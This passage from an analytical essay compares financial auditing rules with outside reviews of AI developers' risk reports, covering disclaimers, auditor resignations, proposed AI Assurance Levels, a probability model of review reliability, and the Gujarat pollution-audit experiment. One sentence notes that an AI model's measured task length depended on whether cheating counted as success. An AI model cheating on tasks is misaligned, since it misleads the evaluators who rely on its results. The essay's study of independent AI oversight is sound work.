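The auditor must also consider what the refusal implies about the risk of fraud. If managers demand such a limitation before the work starts, and it would lead to a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor generally must not accept the job as an audit.

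Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

### An invented AI review

Suppose a developer rates its risk as low on three threat models: novices making biological weapons, criminals hacking into companies, and AI speeding up AI research. It supports all three ratings with tests of its most capable model, which it uses only internally. It lets a reviewer read the full risk report but not run that model, and it hands over 200 of its 400 test records.

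The missing evidence is material, because the ratings depend on what the main model can do. The reviewer looks for other evidence and finds none, because no other outsider has tested the model. The gap is also pervasive, because a mistake about the model's abilities could undermine all three ratings.

The reviewer therefore can't give a qualified opinion. It should ask for the model and the records, and go to the developer's board if the managers refuse. If that fails, it should withdraw, which a reviewer can usually do when the review is voluntary. If it had to finish the review, it would issue a disclaimer of opinion, which might read: "We do not express an opinion on whether the risk is low. The developer did not let us test its most capable model and withheld half of its test records."

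The reviewer has no basis for an adverse opinion, because it hasn't shown that the risk is higher than the developer says. It also can't agree that the risk is low just because the report is well argued, since the report is only the developer's account of evidence that the reviewer couldn't check.

How the developer chose the 200 records matters more than the fact that they are only half of the total. Auditors routinely examine samples, but they choose the samples themselves. Here the developer could have held back every record that looked bad.

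If the reviewer could run the main model and the missing records covered only hacking, it could probably give a qualified opinion instead, accepting the risk report except for the possible effects of the missing hacking tests. But if hacking accounted for most of the total risk, the gap might still be pervasive. No rule settles whether it is, so two competent reviewers might give different opinions.

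Auditors who disclaim an opinion must still report any other problems they know of that would have changed their opinion, so a disclaimer doesn't discard everything the reviewer learned. Accountants also do narrower jobs, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they report what they found and give no overall opinion. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident resembled one of these, because it answered seven agreed questions without judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A reviewer can do useful work on such terms, as long as nobody presents it as an audit of the company.

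### When the auditor leaves

A company can't easily hide a dispute by changing auditors. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the departing auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must give a statement of its reasons for leaving. The statement goes to the company and the FRC, and normally also to Companies House, the public register, as the FRC's *Change of Auditor Flow Chart for Audit Firms* shows. Auditors of other companies don't have to give a statement if they leave at the normal end of their term, or if their reasons are routine and there is nothing shareholders or creditors need to know.

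The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can block it only if it finds that the auditor is seeking needless publicity for something defamatory. If the auditor leaves before its term ends, the company usually has to give the regulator its own reasons too. In the United States, a listed company has to announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

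In METR's study of four companies, a participant could have left without public notice. A reviewer bound by a nondisclosure agreement may not be able to explain why it quit. Under audit rules, the developer and the reviewer would both have to explain the departure, and the developer would need a court's approval to keep the reviewer's explanation from its shareholders.

But a duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee useful ones. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales discusses the problem in *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022). Donald Brydon, who led an independent review of British auditing, suggested that the vast majority of resignation statements contained little of substance. He proposed that auditors answer set questions, including whether they left because the company had withheld information or managers wouldn't cooperate.

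ICAEW thought these questions were helpful but warned that auditors might need legal advice before answering, which would cause delays. AI reviewers could reduce the delays by agreeing on the questions in their contracts. If a reviewer answered "yes" to the question about withheld information, the public would learn something important without any secrets being revealed.

### Why a short opinion is enough

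The central sentence of an audit opinion is much the same for almost every company. Readers can use it because they know roughly what work the auditor had to do and what could happen to an auditor who didn't do it.

Common standards give "qualified" the same meaning in every audit report. METR also uses redaction summary statements to warn readers about missing evidence, but no outside standard determines when it must qualify a statement. Licensing keeps people without the required credentials from signing audit reports. *Companies Act 2006* makes it an offence for people who aren't on the official register to call themselves registered auditors, while anyone can claim to be an AI auditor.

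Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful. A company can sue its auditor for negligence, and in Britain an auditor who knowingly or recklessly includes a materially misleading statement in an audit report commits a crime. Regulators also inspect auditors' work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors can read the firms' working papers, which investors never see.

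An inspector would be especially useful in AI. After Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed, no outside body had the job of reading that evidence and judging METR's work. An inspector could do both without publishing the evidence.

### The proposed AI assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose much of this system for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*, including standard contracts, accredited auditors, and a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or other organizations that might do the auditing, so they have some stake in the proposal.

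They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level tells readers how thoroughly the auditor looked, while the conclusion tells them what the auditor found. The access builds up from one level to the next:

| Level | Main access the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss | Time and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a system through an API, with chain of thought and removable filters; some internal information; written statements from the company | Differences between what the company writes and what it does; any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
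| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of all models; training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or several parties colluding | Several years; several million dollars a year |
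| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams; tamper-evident records; checks on computer chips; short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's word, while one at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and others invested heavily.

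They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 had some features of AAL-2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one subject. The METR team now inside Anthropic has wider access, but it can't reach AAL-3 while the company withholds its models' architecture. The invented review above wouldn't reach even AAL-1, because the reviewer couldn't use the main model.

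The paper is right to emphasize auditing whole companies. It warns that an auditor can examine a company's best-behaved product correctly and still miss a riskier system elsewhere. The contractor chats that Anthropic left unfiltered are a good example.

The proposal would also give the full audit report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. This would give the public more than the White House accord, which promises no public report from the auditors.

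One proposal goes further than the auditing rules cited to support it. If a company refuses access without good reason, the proposal would have the auditor draw an adverse inference and assume that the hidden evidence is unfavorable. Under ISA 705, auditors should reconsider the risk of fraud in such a case, but they still need evidence of actual errors to give an adverse opinion. A refusal normally leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer of opinion or the auditor's withdrawal. An adverse inference would punish secrecy more severely, but it could also make a safe company with valuable secrets look dangerous. A disclaimer is more accurate, and a regulator could still penalize the company by refusing to accept the risk report, as the SEC does with accounts that carry a disclaimer.

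### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants apply agreed rules. For example, a company normally has to value its stock of goods at what it cost or what it would sell for, whichever is lower. Two auditors with the same records should get similar figures, and they can measure an error in pounds.

Reviewers of AI risk have few such rules. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, for example, depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI. Without such criteria, a qualified opinion might mean that a developer had misstated its evidence, or only that the reviewer preferred another method.

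Materiality is also harder to judge in a threat model than in financial statements. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax. But suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer puts it at 3 in 10,000. The difference in expected deaths could be enormous, yet well within the uncertainty of both estimates, so a reviewer could reasonably call it material or immaterial.

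AI reviewers have good reason not to borrow the word "unqualified" too soon. Readers would probably trust such an opinion as much as a clean set of accounts before the field had done the work to justify that trust. The rules on access don't have this problem. Section 498 of the Companies Act requires auditors who couldn't get necessary information to report that fact, and AI reviewers could do the same without any agreement on how to measure risk. The same section requires joint auditors who disagree about certain required statements to publish each auditor's opinion and the reasons for the disagreement. That rule would suit Anthropic's plan to have several evaluators, especially while experts differ so much.

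Financial accounts also cover a year that has ended, while an AI developer can change its models or filters the day after a review. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true. That makes sense, but nobody has settled how large a change should make them lapse, and a developer that updates its products every week might never have a valid audit for long.

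Companies pay their own auditors, which is a serious weakness of financial auditing that AI reviewing could easily share. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a strong reason to keep Enron happy and sometimes had to check arrangements it had helped design. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB and restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but companies still pay their auditors.

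An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how reviewers are paid matters, though a company that pays its reviewer isn't necessarily buying a good result. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools of money run by regulators, and industry levies as other possible sources of funding. AI companies could adopt one of these more easily now than after large review firms have come to depend on fees from them. Anthropic already pays Accenture directly to evaluate its models. METR takes no fee but still needs Anthropic's permission to do another review, so reviewers would also need a right of access like the one in section 499, whoever pays them.

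## How much a favourable review should reassure an outsider

A reviewer may approve a risk report because the report is sound. But the reviewer may also have missed a serious flaw, or found one and been unable to publish it. Readers usually can't tell which of these happened, but they can work out how much the review's terms should affect their confidence in it.

### Finding a flaw and publishing it

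Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risk report contains a serious flaw, one that would overturn its conclusion. If the flaw exists, the reviewer finds it with probability d, which depends mostly on access. If the reviewer finds it, the public hears about it with probability s, which depends mostly on publication rights. The public therefore learns of an existing flaw with probability d × s, or ds. If reviewers never raise false alarms, the chance that a report is flawed despite a favorable review is:

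0.2(1 − ds) / (0.2(1 − ds) + 0.8)

The numerator is the share of reports that are flawed but still get a favourable review. The denominator is the share of all reports, flawed or sound, that get one. The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary reports, 200 of them flawed. All the numbers are invented.

| Terms | d | s | Flaws found | Flaws published | Favorable reviews | Flawed reports among them |
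|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate access, strong publication rights | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 910 | 110 (about 12%) |
| Wide access, weak publication rights | 0.9 | 0.4 | 180 | 72 | 928 | 128 (about 14%) |
| Wide access, strong publication rights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 180 | 162 | 838 | 38 (about 4.5%) |

Reviewers with wide access but weak publication rights find 80 more flaws than reviewers with moderate access and strong rights, but the public hears about 18 fewer. Better access would hardly help, because even if reviewers found every flaw, a 40% chance of publication would leave 13% of favourably reviewed reports flawed. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that it had shown a reviewer nearly everything, and readers would still learn less than from a reviewer who saw half as much but could speak freely.

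The result also depends on the 20% starting figure. On the best terms in the table, a favourable review should take a reader who began with a 50% suspicion of a flaw down to about 16%, and one who began at 5% down to about 1%.

Nobody has measured d or s for a real AI review, so readers have to estimate them from the review's terms and what the reviewer has published before. Criticism in an otherwise favourable review is some evidence that s isn't very low. In its 2025 pilot review, for example, METR disclosed that one disagreement about what Anthropic's tests could have missed had slightly reduced its confidence that the risk was low. That suggests METR could publish moderate criticism of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that METR could have published a finding that the model was dangerous.

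### Private repairs and other complications

The formula ignores flaws that developers fix privately, and counting those fixes can reverse the ranking. With wide access and weak publication rights, reviewers found 108 flaws that were never made public. If developers repaired all of them, only 20 of the 928 favourably reviewed reports, or about 2%, would still be flawed. The same assumption changes little under moderate access, where reviewers would still miss 100 flaws and 11% of favourably reviewed reports would remain flawed. A favourable review would be equally reassuring under the two arrangements if developers repaired about one in six of the unpublished flaws.

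Readers should care more about what reviewers can see if they trust the developer to act on private criticism, and more about what reviewers can publish if they don't. Anthropic has a decent record of acting on such criticism, since it corrected many of the problems METR raised in drafts. But a developer can fix a report by softening a sentence without making its models any safer. Developers also make fixes partly because the criticism might be published, so weak publication rights might lead to fewer fixes.

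False alarms matter less for favourable reviews. If reviewers with wide access and strong rights also wrongly condemned 10% of sound reports, the chance of a flaw after a favourable review would rise only from 4.5% to 5%. Unfavourable reviews would be much less conclusive, though, because about a third would be wrong.

A developer's choice of terms can be informative. A company with little to hide loses less by granting wide access, so readers might reasonably start below 20% for a company that offers it and above 20% for one that refuses.

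### When no review appears

The calculation so far assumes that a review is always published, with the flaw left out if necessary. But a developer with a veto could block the whole review, and a company that can leave a project unannounced could do much the same.

In the example of reviewers with wide access, suppose developers block the entire review in the 108 cases where reviewers find a flaw but the public doesn't hear about it. Suppose also that 5% of the 820 favourable reviews, or 41, go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as a key reviewer leaving. Of the 149 missing reviews, 109 would concern flawed reports. A reader who knew that a review had begun but never appeared should therefore put the chance of a flaw at about 73%.

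A reader who didn't know a review had begun would learn far less from the lack of a published one. Suppose there are another 1,000 reports that nobody tried to review, each also with a 20% chance of a flaw. Without a list of the reviews that started, readers can't tell these from the 149 whose reviews were blocked or abandoned. The chance of a flaw in a report with no published review is then only about 27%, hardly more than the initial 20%. An announcement at the outset, naming the reviewer and the report, would let readers identify those 149 and put the chance of a flaw in each at 73%.

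Published favourable reviews are more reliable in this example, with only about 2% of them concerning flawed reports, because a developer can suppress a finding only by suppressing the whole review. If reviewers who fear a veto leave out the finding themselves, favourable reviews become less reliable again, and outsiders can't see that anything is missing.

In theory, developers gain little by withholding a review if readers treat silence as a bad sign. Developers with excellent reviews will publish them, those with fairly good reviews will then publish to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of reasoning in a simple game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the receiving end were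 not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of AI reviews get very little such feedback, because they rarely find out what a missing review would have contained.

Readers can also be too suspicious. If half of all favorable reviews were missing or badly delayed for innocent reasons, the chance of a flaw when a review is missing would fall from 73% to about 23%. A missing review is strong evidence only if reviews normally arrive on time, so readers need an expected date as well as an announcement. The White House accord sets no deadline for its auditors to finish. According to Stan, the companies also agreed to announce a timeline for their technical safety controls by December 31. They could easily add a completion date for the audit.

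### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have used pollution auditors to test whether better terms make reviewers more truthful. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, though a proper one would have cost considerably more at most plants. Some auditors probably never took the measurements they reported.

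The regulator in Gujarat already certified auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. These safeguards had not been enough, and people now propose the same kinds of rules for AI auditors.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

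- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

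Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a much lower reading would.

The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

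With these results, we can roughly repeat the earlier calculation using real data, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were truly over the limit, and a favourable report lowered that chance only to about 34%. Under the new terms, a favourable report lowered it from about 38% to 8%. The difference reflects a rise in ds, the chance that an auditor reports a true violation, from roughly 0.35 to 0.86.

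The plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The effect came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system also contributed, and limiting their influence reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.

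Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomized that change.

### Choosing the reviewer and paying the reviewer

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes a later experiment in which participants played auditors judging a supplier's social responsibility. They were more lenient if the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence looked bad. Payment alone did not make them more lenient. The lenient auditors didn't have a better opinion of the supplier's practices and seem to have been returning a favor.

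If that result carries over to AI, refusing fees solves the less important half of the problem. METR takes no money from developers, but developers still choose whether to invite it. Anthropic both chose Accenture and pays it, the combination that produced leniency in the experiment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself.

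Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. The national government then introduced random assignment, which took effect in each town when the previous auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with those that switched later. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could hope for a second, which is suggestive evidence that auditors had been trying to please the mayor. An outside reviewer of an AI threat model who hopes to be invited back has a similar incentive.

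### What would be harder with AI

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and nearly 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list, but only a handful of organizations can review an AI developer's threat models. Expertise matters too, since Vannutelli found larger improvements with more expert auditors. A randomly chosen reviewer who doesn't understand the evidence would have a high s and a low d, so a favourable review from them would reassure readers very little.

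Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they might audit. They recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They accept that the small pool of experts may require exceptions, as long as auditors justify and disclose them. Even without random selection, a regulator or an independent fund could choose among the few suitable reviewers, so that at least the developer doesn't make the choice.

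Back-checks would work for only part of an AI review. A second team could rerun a test, reread a random sample of transcripts or repeat an interview, but it could not check the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe against the true value. Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore reward them only for the parts that someone can measure. A regulator could also estimate d by planting known errors in a practice report and counting how many a reviewer finds.

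Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters. It could close a plant that filed no audit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. That is probably why more honest audits led to cleaner water. Selecting reviewers independently might make AI reviews just as honest, but without a regulator, customer or investor prepared to act on the results, developers would have less reason to reduce the risks reviewers found.
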